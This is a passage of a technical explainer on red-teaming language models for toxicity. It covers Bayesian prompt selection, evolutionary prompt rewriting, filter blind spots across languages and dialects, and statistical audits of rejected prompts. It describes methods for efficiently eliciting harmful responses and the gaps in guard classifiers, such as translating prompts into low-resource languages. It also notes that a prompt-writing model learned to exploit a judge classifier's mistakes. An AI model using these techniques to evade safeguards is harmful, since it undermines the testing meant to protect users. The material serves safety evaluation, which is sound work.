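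A near-copy of the tested prompt has a predicted score close to the tested prompt's score $y$, with little uncertainty. The prediction for an unrelated prompt stays at the average, and its uncertainty does not shrink.

The model combines all the tested prompts, but doubling their number makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Lee and colleagues therefore fit the model to no more than 1,000 tested prompts at a time, chosen to be far apart. One version of the method also appends the prompt's own offensiveness score to the embedding.

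#### Balancing likely failures against new ones

The ranking uses expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt would beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero. Uncertainty raises this value because an unpredictable prompt might produce a large improvement, and poor results carry no penalty.

The penalty is based on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with other texts. Self-BLEU applies it within a set by comparing each text with all the others and averaging the results, so a high value means repetitive wording. In practice, the method compares each candidate with a sample of up to 500 failures found so far. If $g$ is this overlap and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, the expected improvement is

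$$\text{EI} = (m-\lambda g-V)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m-\lambda g-V}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. $V$ is the best value among the tested prompts, after the same penalty. In calculating $V$, the method counts any score above zero as zero. One extremely toxic response therefore doesn't raise the bar for later prompts, which suits a search for many failures.

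#### One selection step

Suppose $\mu$ is −0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.4. One tested prompt scored 0.6, a failure, and another scored −0.8. With $\lambda = 0.5$, suppose the best tested prompt has an overlap of 0.3, so $V = 0 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = -0.15$. Without a penalty, $V$ is zero. The step has four invented candidates to choose from:

| Candidate | $\rho$ | $m$ | $s$ | $g$ | EI without penalty | EI with penalty |
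|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near-copy of the failure | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| B: same subject as the failure, new wording | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| C: unlike anything tested | 0 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| D: near-copy of the harmless prompt | 0.9 | −0.77 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A ranks well above the others without the penalty, but the penalty puts B slightly ahead, even though A is more likely to fail. C has some value because its score is so uncertain, while D has almost none.

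B takes the first place in the batch. To fill the other nine, the method looks only at the 200 prompts with the highest expected improvement. It repeatedly adds the one that most increases the determinant of the batch's covariance matrix. For two prompts with uncertainties $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $\rho$, this determinant is

$$s_1^2 s_2^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

It is close to zero for two near-copies and large for two unrelated prompts with uncertain scores. If C is among the 200 and unrelated to B, C takes the second place in the batch. The predicted score no longer matters at this stage, so only the limit of 200 keeps out prompts with little chance of producing a toxic response.

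### What each rule found

The main test gave each rule 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Two pools contained questions written by the language models Bloom and OPT-66B, and three came from existing dialogue datasets. Random choice gives an estimate of each pool's base rate, which makes it possible to estimate recall as well. The last column is calculated in this way from the reported hit rates and the rounded pool sizes:

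| Pool | Prompts | Random | Most offensive | Adaptive | Adaptive with offensiveness score | Recall of adaptive with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 31% |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% | 50% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 75% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 82% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 72% |

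Most of the improvement over random choice came from scoring prompts for offensiveness. On the OPT-66B pool, sending the most offensive prompts raised the hit rate about tenfold, and adaptive selection with the same score raised it by another quarter. Adaptive selection without the score had a hit rate of only 11.4%, but on the same pool with a different chatbot, GODEL, its hit rate was 40.8%, compared with 44.9% for the most offensive prompts.

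Hit rates are low on two of the dialogue datasets because their pools contain few failures. ConvAI2's pool has only about 1,280, so even a perfect rule could not exceed a 6.4% hit rate with 20,000 queries. Both rules that used the offensiveness score found about three quarters of these failures. When the pool is small and the query budget is large, a better selection rule can therefore look no better than a simple one.

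Lee and colleagues also measured the correlation between each prompt's offensiveness and the judge's score for the exchange. It was 0.24 for Bloom, 0.35 for Empathetic Dialogues, 0.41 for ConvAI2 and 0.46 for OPT-66B. Even at 0.46, prompt offensiveness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. But the budget covered just 2% of the Bloom pool and 4% of the OPT-66B pool, and even with a weak correlation, the very top of a ranking can have a much higher failure rate than the rest.

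The selection rules ranked in a similar order on two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries each from the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool. On a friendly chatbot, choosing prompts at random had a hit rate of 10.7%, choosing the most offensive prompts 40.8%, and choosing adaptively with the score 52.5%. On a sarcastic chatbot, the hit rates were 35.5%, 85.4% and 88.1%.

#### When the most toxic prompts do worse than random ones

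On *RealToxicityPrompts*, with 10,000 queries and GPT-3 as the stated target, choosing the most toxic prompts gave a hit rate of 24.0%, compared with 34.1% for choosing at random. Adaptive selection reached 50.6%, and 59.1% when it also used the toxicity score. The score can help an adaptive rule even when higher scores go with fewer hits because, unlike a fixed ranking, the rule can adjust to the results.

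These figures may not be good evidence about GPT-3, however. Lee and colleagues used continuations stored with the dataset, which they describe as GPT-3's, rather than querying the model. Their result is hard to reconcile with Gehman and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 produced toxic continuations more often after toxic prompts, perhaps because the stored texts were actually the second halves of the original web sentences. Gehman and colleagues sampled those sentences by overall toxicity, so a mild first half would often have had a toxic second half.

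#### Removing the offensive prompts

In another test, Lee and colleagues removed every prompt that their classifier labeled offensive from the Bloom pool. Randomly chosen prompts still had a hit rate of 0.6%, compared with 0.8% before the removal, so up to three quarters of the failures came from prompts that a toxicity classifier would not have flagged. Choosing the remaining prompts with the highest offensiveness scores gave a hit rate of 3.1%, and adaptive selection gave 6.4%.

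A version of the method that edits prompts did better, at 15.6%. It replaces up to three words in a prompt, using suggestions from a language model that fills in blanks. One Gaussian process chooses which prompt to edit, and another chooses the edits. In one case, the original prompt asked the chatbot GODEL what it thought of the Geneva Conventions, and the edited prompt asked what it had disliked about them. GODEL replied to the edited prompt by insulting the people who wrote the conventions.

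This version creates new prompts, so it isn't limited to the failures already in the pool. On the full ConvAI2 pool, it had a hit rate of 45.0%, or about 9,000 failures, roughly seven times as many as the original prompts contained. However, many of these failures may have the same underlying cause.

#### How far to trust the results

The judge for the chatbots scored each prompt and response together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score even when the response was harmless. This would favour the rule that sends the most offensive prompts, and any rule that uses prompt offensiveness as a feature.

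Human raters checked 500 exchanges from the editing method on ConvAI2. The judge had flagged 224 of these as offensive, and the raters agreed about 131 (58%). They also found 55 offensive exchanges that the judge had missed, bringing their total to 186, a hit rate of 37%. The raters counted 48 offensive exchanges in 500 for each of two prompt-writing methods from Perez and colleagues, so the editing method still found far more. Lee and colleagues report no such check for the rules that only select prompts.

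The adaptive methods also found slightly more varied failures than the competing rules, as measured by Self-BLEU. This was partly by design, because in most of the chatbot tests Lee and colleagues set the method's diversity target 0.1 points below the competing rule's Self-BLEU and adjusted $\lambda$ after every batch to meet it. Self-BLEU also measures only wording, so ten insults with different vocabulary count as varied.

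It is less certain that the method would work on a current model. At Fable 5.1's failure rate of 0.47% on harmful requests, there is a 79% chance that 50 random prompts contain no failure. The method could still work in that case. The chance was about two in three on the Bloom pool, where adaptive selection achieved 13 times the hit rate of random choice because it could learn from differences between scores below the threshold. If a model refuses in much the same words each time, its scores may vary too little for the method to learn much, so a tester might need a larger random start or a filter trained in advance.

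Adaptive selection avoids most of the cost of building a separate training set, because every query it learns from is also a test. But each batch depends on the results of the previous one, so the method needs frequent access to the target and is poorly suited to the half-price batch services described earlier. Sending hundreds of prompts per round instead of ten would reduce the waiting, but the selection model would be updated less often.

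### Selecting for variety alone

A tester without a useful score can choose prompts that differ from those already sent. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tried this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with 46 tasks such as logic puzzles and text classification. They counted wrong answers, rather than toxic ones, as failures.

One method draws some candidate prompts from the pool and measures each one's distance to every prompt already tested. It then sends the candidate farthest from its nearest tested prompt. The best distance measure used file compression. Two similar texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, so the extra space indicates how different they are.

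The researchers scored each ordering of the prompts by how early it found the failures. A random order scores about 50, and higher is better. The compression method averaged 53.5, about 7% higher than random order. It scored 82.6 on a task about following directions, but did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks, with a low of 35.6 on a logic task. A measure based on the meaning of the prompts did better on some tasks but showed no significant improvement overall.

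Yoon and colleagues also tried avoiding only the areas around prompts that the model had answered correctly, so that the search could stay close to a failure and find others like it. This improved the compression method's score on 32 of the 46 tasks, but by only about 1% on average. In toxicity testing, staying near failures helps to establish a pattern, while moving away from them gives a better chance of finding a new type of failure.

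The small average gain suggests that variety is a poor substitute for a score that predicts failure. Variety may be more useful for avoiding near-copies among prompts that already score well, as in the batches of Bayesian red teaming.

### Rules for finding failures and rules for measuring them

The rule that finds the most failures is often poor for estimating how common they are. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 13 selection rules on 17 models that classify computer code. They repeated earlier research on image classifiers to see whether its conclusions held for language models. Each rule selected 200 inputs, and the researchers ran each combination 30 times.

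These are the results for one task, detecting whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The score was the gap between the model's two highest class probabilities, with a small gap indicating a likely mistake:

| Rule | Failures found in 200 tests | Typical error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.6 | 2.5 percentage points |
| Proportional to score, with repeats allowed | 44.9 | 2.2 |
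| Favouring high scores, without repeats (RHC-S) | 91.5 | 11.1 |
| Adaptive, with some random exploration (DeepEST) | 76.6 | 4.9 |
| Random choice within bands of similar scores (KCenterHT) | 42.1 | 2.2 |

RHC-S found more than twice as many failures as random choice, but its estimate of the model's accuracy was more than four times as far off as random choice's, even after a correction for the uneven sampling. KCenterHT, which spreads its tests over the whole range of scores, gave the most reliable accuracy estimates across the three tasks in the study but found hardly more failures than random choice.

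The best rule for finding failures also changed with the task. For predicting technical debt (shortcuts in code that cause problems later), the most successful rule divided the inputs into bands by score and gave more tests to bands where failures were common or still uncertain. When the score measured how unusual an input was for the model, this rule found 126 failures, compared with 80 for random choice. With the probability gap as the score, it found only 91, so changing the score made more difference here than many changes of rule.

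Asgari and colleagues calculate their scores from the model's output or internal state, so every input must be run through the model before selection. Their rules therefore reduce the number of answers to check, but not the number of queries. In a toxicity test, the rules would be most useful when people judge the responses and can read only some of them.

### Spending queries on better prompts

The rules described so far choose prompts from a pool, except for the editing version of Bayesian red teaming. Evolutionary searches use queries to improve the prompts, because the target has to answer each rewrite before the search can keep or discard it.

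EvoTox, the search method in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, starts from a single harmful question. A second language model writes five new versions, each with a different slant such as sexism or insults, and the target model answers all five. The version with the most toxic response becomes the starting point for the next round, unless the previous prompt drew a more toxic one. Ten rounds take 50 queries, and the rewriting and scoring add 22% to 35% to the running time on average.

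The researchers ran each set-up 100 times on three open models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. EvoTox's advantage over ready-made prompts, described earlier, is in the score of the most toxic response in each run, not the number of failures. The search levelled off at an average score of about 0.35, below the usual failure threshold of 0.5, so one EvoTox run might use 50 queries without finding a failure.

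ToxSearch, by Shelar and Desell, evolves many prompts at once. It starts with 100 harmful questions and changes them in 12 ways, including swapping words for their opposites, translating a prompt into another language and back, and merging two prompts. It sends every valid new prompt to the target once. Early versions kept a fixed number of prompts, quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses. The final version decides which prompts to keep by how close their scores are to the best so far, so the number varies and several topics can remain.

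For all 12 kinds of change, the new prompts led to responses that were less toxic on average than those from the original prompts. Only 2% to 8% of attempts, depending on the kind of change, produced a prompt that joined the top group. Showing the prompt writer the ten best prompts so far and asking for another had the highest rate, but 44% of those attempts were invalid, for example because the writer refused. Swapping words for their opposites was more dependable, with 6% of attempts reaching the top group and only 5% invalid.

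A filter between the prompt writer and the target could avoid some of this waste. The editing version of Bayesian red teaming already uses one. For each prompt, it can score up to 2,400 possible edits with its Gaussian process before sending one to the target, whereas EvoTox sends all five of its rewrites. The studies used different targets and judges, so their results don't show which approach finds more failures per query.

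## Which failures the filter hides

A filter misses some types of failure more often than others. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 failures in the invented pool of 100,000 prompts are overt, meaning that the prompt itself looks abusive. The other 100 are covert, such as slurs that the target adds to an innocent-looking story. If the filter passes 65% of the overt failures and 15% of the covert ones, the tester gets these results:

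| Type | In the pool | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 900 (90%) | 585 (97.5%) | 315 |
| Covert | 100 (10%) | 15 (2.5%) | 85 |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

Overall recall is still 60% and the hit rate is still 10.8%, so neither figure reveals the imbalance.

A developer who trains the target to avoid these failures will use 39 overt examples for every covert one. Suppose the training removes every overt failure but no covert ones. Repeating the test would find 15 failures instead of 600, which looks like a fortyfold improvement. The pool would still contain 100 failures, down from 1,000, so the real improvement is tenfold, and all the remaining failures are of the type the filter is worst at finding.

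*Active Attacks* reports an uneven repair of this kind in real models. The researchers trained two automatic prompt writers with the same number of queries and collected 1,024 prompts from each, with one set more varied than the other. They then fine-tuned one copy of the target to refuse each set. The less varied prompts worked only 0.07% of the time on the copy trained on the more varied set, while the more varied prompts still worked 31.28% of the time on the copy trained on the less varied set. Neither writer used a filter, but the result shows how much a repair can depend on which failures the tester found.

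A high hit rate doesn't show whether the prompts are varied. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write prompts without rewarding it for variety. About 98% of its prompts worked on Google's Gemma 2B, but they were almost identical. A method designed to find varied prompts had a hit rate of 85%, and its prompts still worked on copies of Gemma that the researchers had trained to refuse the other methods' prompts.

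### Prompts that do not look toxic

A filter based on prompt toxicity tends to reject prompts that look harmless, even when they cause failures. In one of the pools used to test Bayesian red teaming, up to three quarters of the failures came from prompts that a classifier had not labelled offensive.

Even hateful prompts can get low scores if they contain no obviously hateful words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured this with public test sets in eleven languages. They compared implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, with harmless texts that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. These are the results for English:

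| System | Implicit hate flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 39.3% | 52.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 57.9% | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.0% | 41.3% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 91.4% | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 99.3% | 60.7% | 0.87 |

The ranking score is the chance that the system scores a random hateful statement above a random look-alike, so random guessing would get 0.5. The keyword list doesn't produce scores, so its figure is its average accuracy on the two groups. Individual native speakers scored 0.99 by that measure.

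The keyword list flagged text that only resembled hate more often than actual hate, and the toxicity classifier could barely distinguish the two. The last three systems, which are guard models (language models trained to recognise unsafe requests and responses), did much better.

Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems, though the models and test sets are public. Even a system that detected implicit hate perfectly could miss the covert failures in the example, because a request for an innocent-looking story may contain no hate.

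### Failures unlike the training examples

A surrogate model trained on the target's responses can learn that some innocent-looking prompts elicit toxic responses, but only if its training data contains similar examples. DistillSeq's filter, for instance, was trained on half-sentences from web pages, which provide little evidence about prompts in other forms.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured how well learning from known failures carries over to new ones. They used the 14 categories of harmful content in Llama Guard's safety policy. They trained their prompt writer on its successes in the nine categories where it already succeeded more than 10% of the time, then tested it on the other five. Its success rate rose two- to fourfold in both groups, so learning from known failures also helped it find new ones.

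But with more than 3,000 training examples per category, performance on the five new categories began to fall, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. A filter trained on more and more examples of the same failures could also overfit, although this experiment trained a model to write prompts rather than select them. All 14 categories also came from a list written in advance, so the experiment couldn't test types of failure that nobody had thought of.

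### Blind spots shared with the judge

A filter trained on the judge's labels inherits the judge's mistakes. If the judge overlooks one kind of toxic response, it will probably miss those responses even when a few of the prompts that draw them pass the filter. Responses the judge misses don't count as failures under the definition used here, so they don't lower the filter's recall.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) notes that judges that search for fixed patterns detect those patterns accurately but can miss other ways of achieving the same harmful goal. These judges can also misclassify an unfamiliar form of refusal as a successful attack.

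In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper and colleagues argue that using a ready-made classifier assumes someone already knows what the failure looks like. They also argue that red teaming adds little if a classifier can identify failures efficiently, because the developer could use it to remove bad text from the training data or block bad responses. This argument goes somewhat too far for toxicity. A developer who can recognise an insult still may not know which prompts provoke it, and blocking the response leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. But the argument is right about failures the classifier doesn't recognise, because a test that relies on the classifier will miss them.

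In their alternative, the team first samples a wide range of the target's outputs, then has people label them and trains a classifier on the labels. Finally, it trains a language model to write prompts that elicit responses the classifier rates as harmful, with an extra reward for varied prompts.

The first experiment used GPT-2-xl, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. An existing toxicity classifier, standing in for human labellers, marked fewer than 1% of 80,000 sampled sentences as toxic. With the trained prompt writer, the share rose to 31%. Without the reward for variety, the writer produced prompts made up almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of the responses were toxic. Because a ready-made classifier supplied the labels, this experiment shows that the method can work but not that it finds unfamiliar failures.

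The second experiment tried to make GPT-3 write false statements. People labelled 20,000 of its statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The team added the third label after seeing how many statements were opinions, vague or obscure. For comparison, they trained another classifier on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims, and used each classifier to train a prompt writer:

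| Classifier | Outputs called false before training | Outputs called false after training | What the outputs were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-3's own statements | 30% | 74% | Political claims resembling misinformation |
| Trained on CREAK | 61% | 95% | Often toxic or violent text that made no true or false claim |

The CREAK classifier gave the higher success rate, but Casper and colleagues found no tendency for the resulting responses to be untrue. The prompt writer had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

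The two classifiers differed in both the source of their examples and whether they had a "neither" label, so it is unclear which difference mattered more. The 74% figure comes from the better classifier's own labels, and that classifier was only 44% accurate on false statements in a validation set. The researchers judged the outputs by reading examples and did not report how many were actually false.

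### Languages, dialects and topics

A filter can have good overall recall and still miss most failures in one language. The larger Qwen3Guard model flagged 91% of implicit hate in English but only 37% in Arabic and 23% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also flagged 20% of the harmless look-alikes in Hindi, so it could hardly tell them from hate. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters made it better at ranking hate above look-alikes in nine languages but barely changed the ranking in Arabic and Hindi.

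Scores may also not be comparable across languages. The toxicity classifier in the same study typically gave harmless look-alikes a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. If a tester sends the highest-scoring prompts from a pool of several languages, harmless Portuguese prompts could displace toxic French ones. Selecting the top prompts within each language would prevent this, but it wouldn't help much here because the classifier's ranking within each language was also close to chance.

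Targets may fail most often in the languages where filters work poorly. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which translating harmful English prompts into languages with little training data raised the attack success rate against a widely used model from under 1% to 79%. According to *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages including Yoruba and Igala, a model with a 90% safety rating in English may comply with 45% to 65% of harmful prompts in these languages.

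*LSR* also found that models usually refuse harmful requests in English even when the prompt presents them as fiction or historical research, but they handle the same framing less well in the West African languages. A surrogate trained on English responses could therefore learn that such prompts rarely work and reject them in Igala, where they might work often.

The judge may be wrong in these languages too. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their responses were garbled or incomplete, not because they recognised the requests as unsafe. A filter trained on those responses would learn to reject the prompts. If the developer later improves the model's command of the language, the model might then answer the same prompts fluently.

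Dialects within a language can cause the opposite error. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) used toxic-bert, an open toxicity classifier, to score 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the others, and their average score for identity-based hate was nearly nine times as high. Nobody checked which tweets were toxic, and another model had assigned the dialects, so some of the difference could come from what the tweets said. But Sap and others (2019), as summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, traced part of the bias to human labels. People were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its author was probably writing in African American English.

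Scores that are too high waste a tester's queries on harmless prompts in one dialect and leave fewer for everything else. They can also make the target look worse in that dialect because the test contains more of it. The same applies to topics. Ghimire gives two sentences about a man pointing a gun that differ only in his religion. The classifier scored the sentence about a Christian man 0.68 and the one about a Muslim man 0.90. A filter with a cut-off of 0.7 would keep only the second.

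Replacing the classifier with a general language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three such models as toxicity judges in 60 language varieties. Their weakest point was agreement with people, followed by consistency between dialects.

Measuring these differences takes a lot of data. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10%, a test with 100 cases in each will show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. Finding one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest takes about 200 cases per language. To compare a filter's recall across languages, those cases have to be failures. At a base rate of 1%, collecting 200 failures without a filter would take about 20,000 queries per language. A filter that missed 40%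 of failures rather than 10% would require more, because measured rates vary more when the true rate is closer to 50%.

### Retraining on the filter's own selections

Updating the filter with the test results corrects its overestimates better than its underestimates. If the filter overestimates how often a type of prompt produces toxic responses, the tester sends many such prompts and the results bring the estimate down. If the filter underestimates how often this happens, the tester sends few or none, so there is little evidence to bring the estimate up.

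The pool used earlier to compare selection rules shows how this can continue indefinitely. The filter estimated that insults would fail 50% of the time, politics 30% and stories 10%, while the true rates were 30%, 20% and 50%. Suppose the tester always sends the prompts with the highest estimates, retrains the filter, and repeats this with a fresh pool of the same kind. The estimate for insults soon falls to 30%, and then the estimate for politics falls to 20%. After that, the tester sends only insults. No story is ever tested, so the estimate for stories stays at 10%, even though half of them would fail.

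If a filter passes a few prompts of every type, retraining it on those prompts partly corrects it, but the sample is skewed. Covert failures would make up 10% of the failures in a training set drawn at random from the overt and covert pool, but only 2.5% of the failures among the prompts that passed.

The closest measurements come from prompt writers that learn from their own successes. *Active Attacks* reports that the narrower of its two writers kept returning to a few easy subjects, such as finding someone's home address, and that further training did little to broaden its range. The prompts became more varied when the researchers periodically trained the target to refuse those found so far, then restarted the writer from scratch. The old prompts no longer earned a reward, so the new writer had to find different ones. Variety increased for about five rounds and then levelled off, and the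 extra steps added about 6% to training time.

### Measures beyond the hit rate

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* criticises evaluations that report attack success with too little attention to novelty and the range of categories. Without information about both, it is hard to tell whether a model has become safer in general or has only learned to resist familiar attacks.

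Hu and colleagues propose three further measures:

- Coverage is the share of combinations of policy category and language in which more than 10% of the generated prompts succeed. Prompts that are too similar in wording to an earlier success don't count.
- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts. A program finds the topics by grouping prompts with similar meanings.
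- Fidelity compares the generated prompts with real user prompts by how predictable each is to a small language model trained on real ones. A higher value means that the generated prompts are more realistic.

They applied these measures to their prompt writer before and after different kinds of training, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and English prompts:

| Training | Categories covered | Hit rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
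|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Successful prompts | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Successful prompts without near-duplicates | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| As above, with a preference for realistic prompts | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successful prompts nearly tripled the hit rate and covered more categories, but made the prompts less varied and less realistic. Compared with ordinary training, removing near-duplicates from the training data almost doubled diversity and lowered the hit rate by less than four percentage points. Someone choosing by hit rate alone would pick the second row, which has the worst diversity and fidelity in the table.

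Different measures of variety can also give different results. *Active Attacks* found that prompts could appear diverse when compared by meaning yet mostly belong to a few categories of harm. It therefore proposes a categorical distance, which amounts to the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories. In the overt and covert example, this chance is 18% for the failures in the pool and about 5% for those found.

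The result depends on which categories the tester uses. Overt and covert prompts can both lead to insults, threats and slurs, so a filtered test could cover every kind of harm and still miss 85% of the covert failures. Recording the form of the prompt as well as the subject of the response helps. But the tester can calculate these measures only for the failures found, and can't tell that 5% is worrying without knowing that the figure for the pool is 18%.

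### What an unfiltered test would miss

With a fixed budget, an unfiltered test misses most failures too. The filter in the example passes 5,550 prompts. A random selection of the same size covers 5.55% of the pool, so it finds about 5.55% of the failures of each type:

| Type | Found with the filter | Found by random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | 585 | 50 |
| Covert | 15 | 6 |

The filter has poor recall for covert failures but still finds nearly three times as many of them as random selection. A random test shows the mix of failure types more accurately, but a filtered test gives the developer more examples of both types.

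If $r_i$ is the filter's recall for failures of type $i$, $B$ is the number of queries and $N$ the size of the pool, the filtered test finds more failures of that type when

$$r_i > \frac{B}{N}.$$

This assumes the tester sends every prompt that passes and nothing else. If more prompts pass than the tester can send, and the tester chooses among them at random, $r_i$ has to exceed the share of the pool that passes.

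A larger budget can reverse the result. With 20,000 queries, a random test would find about 20 covert failures, more than the 15 that pass the filter. The tester could find about 28 by sending all 5,550 prompts that pass and using the remaining 14,450 queries on randomly chosen rejects.

The comparison should also count the queries used to train the filter. Suppose the tester labels 4,000 random prompts from the pool and then tests the rest with the filter. With one response per label, this takes about 9,300 queries and finds about 18 covert failures, including those found during labelling. A random test of the same size would find 9. With ten responses per label, the total is about 45,300 queries. A random test of that size would find about 45 covert failures, more than the filtered test, though the filtered test would still find more overt ones.

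The figures from Sabadin and colleagues give a rough idea of when real systems meet the condition. In a pool consisting mainly of their harmless look-alikes, filtering with the larger Qwen3Guard would find about 3.5 times as much English implicit hate as a random selection of the same size. In Hindi written in Latin letters, it would find only about 1.2 times as much, and the English keyword list would do worse than random selection. The filters would probably have a larger advantage in a normal pool, because ordinary prompts should be easier to reject than these look-alikes.

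Testers can also combine a strict filter with broad coverage by setting a quota for each type of failure. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 200 harmful behaviours. Two small models answered every prompt five times, and a judge scored the answers. The researchers then sent the 30 highest-scoring prompts for each behaviour to the target. At least one worked for 99.5% of the behaviours on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, a quota guarantees queries only for types the tester has listed, and the experiment doesn't show how well 30 random prompts per behaviour would have worked.

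Repeating the test helps random testing more than filtered testing for types of failure that the filter almost always rejects. Suppose each new pool contains ten failures of some rare type. A random test of 5,550 prompts has a 57% chance of missing all ten, but five such tests with fresh pools have a 6% chance of missing them all. If the filter's recall for that type is 1%, five filtered tests have a 60% chance of finding none.

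## Checking the rejected prompts and correcting the estimates

A tester can estimate how many failures the filter missed by sending a random sample of the rejected prompts to the target model. This audit sample lets the tester measure the filter's recall and the base rate of the pool. It is a poor way to find failures, because most of its prompts will draw harmless responses.

### Running an audit

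The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the filter and its cut-off, and save the full list of rejected prompts.
2. Choose prompts from that list with a random number generator, without looking at them first.
3. Send them to the target with the same system prompt, temperature and number of responses per prompt as in the main test.
4. Have the same judge assess the responses by the same rule.
5. Multiply the share of failures in the sample by the number of rejected prompts.

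In the invented pool of 100,000 prompts, the filter rejected 94,450, and the tester found 600 failures among the rest. Suppose the tester audits 2,000 of the rejected prompts and 8 of them fail. That is 0.4%, and 0.4% of 94,450 is about 378 missed failures:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 378 | 163 to 744 | 400 |
| Recall | 61% | 45% to 79% | 60% |
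| Base rate | 0.98% | 0.76% to 1.34% | 1% |

The intervals are wide because they rest on only eight failures. Halving their width would take about four times as many queries.

Even this rough estimate can distinguish filters that look identical in the main test. An audit of 2,000 prompts would find no failures if the filter had missed none, 8 or 9 on average if it had missed 400, and about 114 if it had missed 5,400.

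Auditing the rejected prompts increases the number of queries by 36%. It finds one failure per 250 queries, compared with one per 9 for prompts that pass the filter.

### Weighting each result

Scaling up the audit is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting, in which each result counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the tester sends prompt $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the estimated number of failures in the pool is

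$$\hat{F} = \sum_{i\ \text{sent}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the prompt fails and 0 if it doesn't. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

A prompt that passes the filter always reaches the target, so it has a weight of 1. A rejected prompt has a 2,000 in 94,450 chance of reaching the target, or about 2.1%, so each failure in the audit represents about 47.2 failures among the rejected prompts. The estimated total is $600 \times 1 + 8 \times 47.2 \approx 978$ failures, or 0.98% of the pool.

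The formula also works when the chance of selection varies from prompt to prompt, such as when the tester audits high-scoring rejects more often than low-scoring ones. But very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If a prompt with a 0.1% chance of selection is audited and fails, it adds 1,000 failures to the estimated total. Most audits would include no such prompt, so their estimates would be too low, while the occasional audit that includes one would give an estimate that is far too high. The estimates would be right on average, but a tester who runs only one audit could get an estimate that is far off.

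### When the audit finds no failures

An audit without failures doesn't prove that the filter missed none. If a share $p$ of the rejected prompts would fail, the chance of finding no failures in $n$ audited prompts is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 2,000 audited prompts, the bound is 0.15%, or about 142 missed failures in the invented pool. With 600 failures found, recall would then be at least 81%. To show at least 95% recall this way, the tester would have to audit about 9,000 rejected prompts and find no failures.

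The bound covers failures of all types together, and an audit can easily miss a rare type. The filter in the example missed 85 covert failures, the kind that follow innocent-looking prompts. An audit of 2,000 prompts would find 1.8 of them on average, and would find none about one time in six. The tester would have to audit about 3,300 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The audit is even less use for estimating recall for the covert type. The main test found 15 covert failures, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many turn up in the audit:

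| Covert failures in the audit | Estimated recall for covert failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 10% |

The true figure is 15%. A difference of one response can therefore change the estimated share of covert failures the filter catches from all of them to a quarter.

### Dividing the rejected prompts into groups

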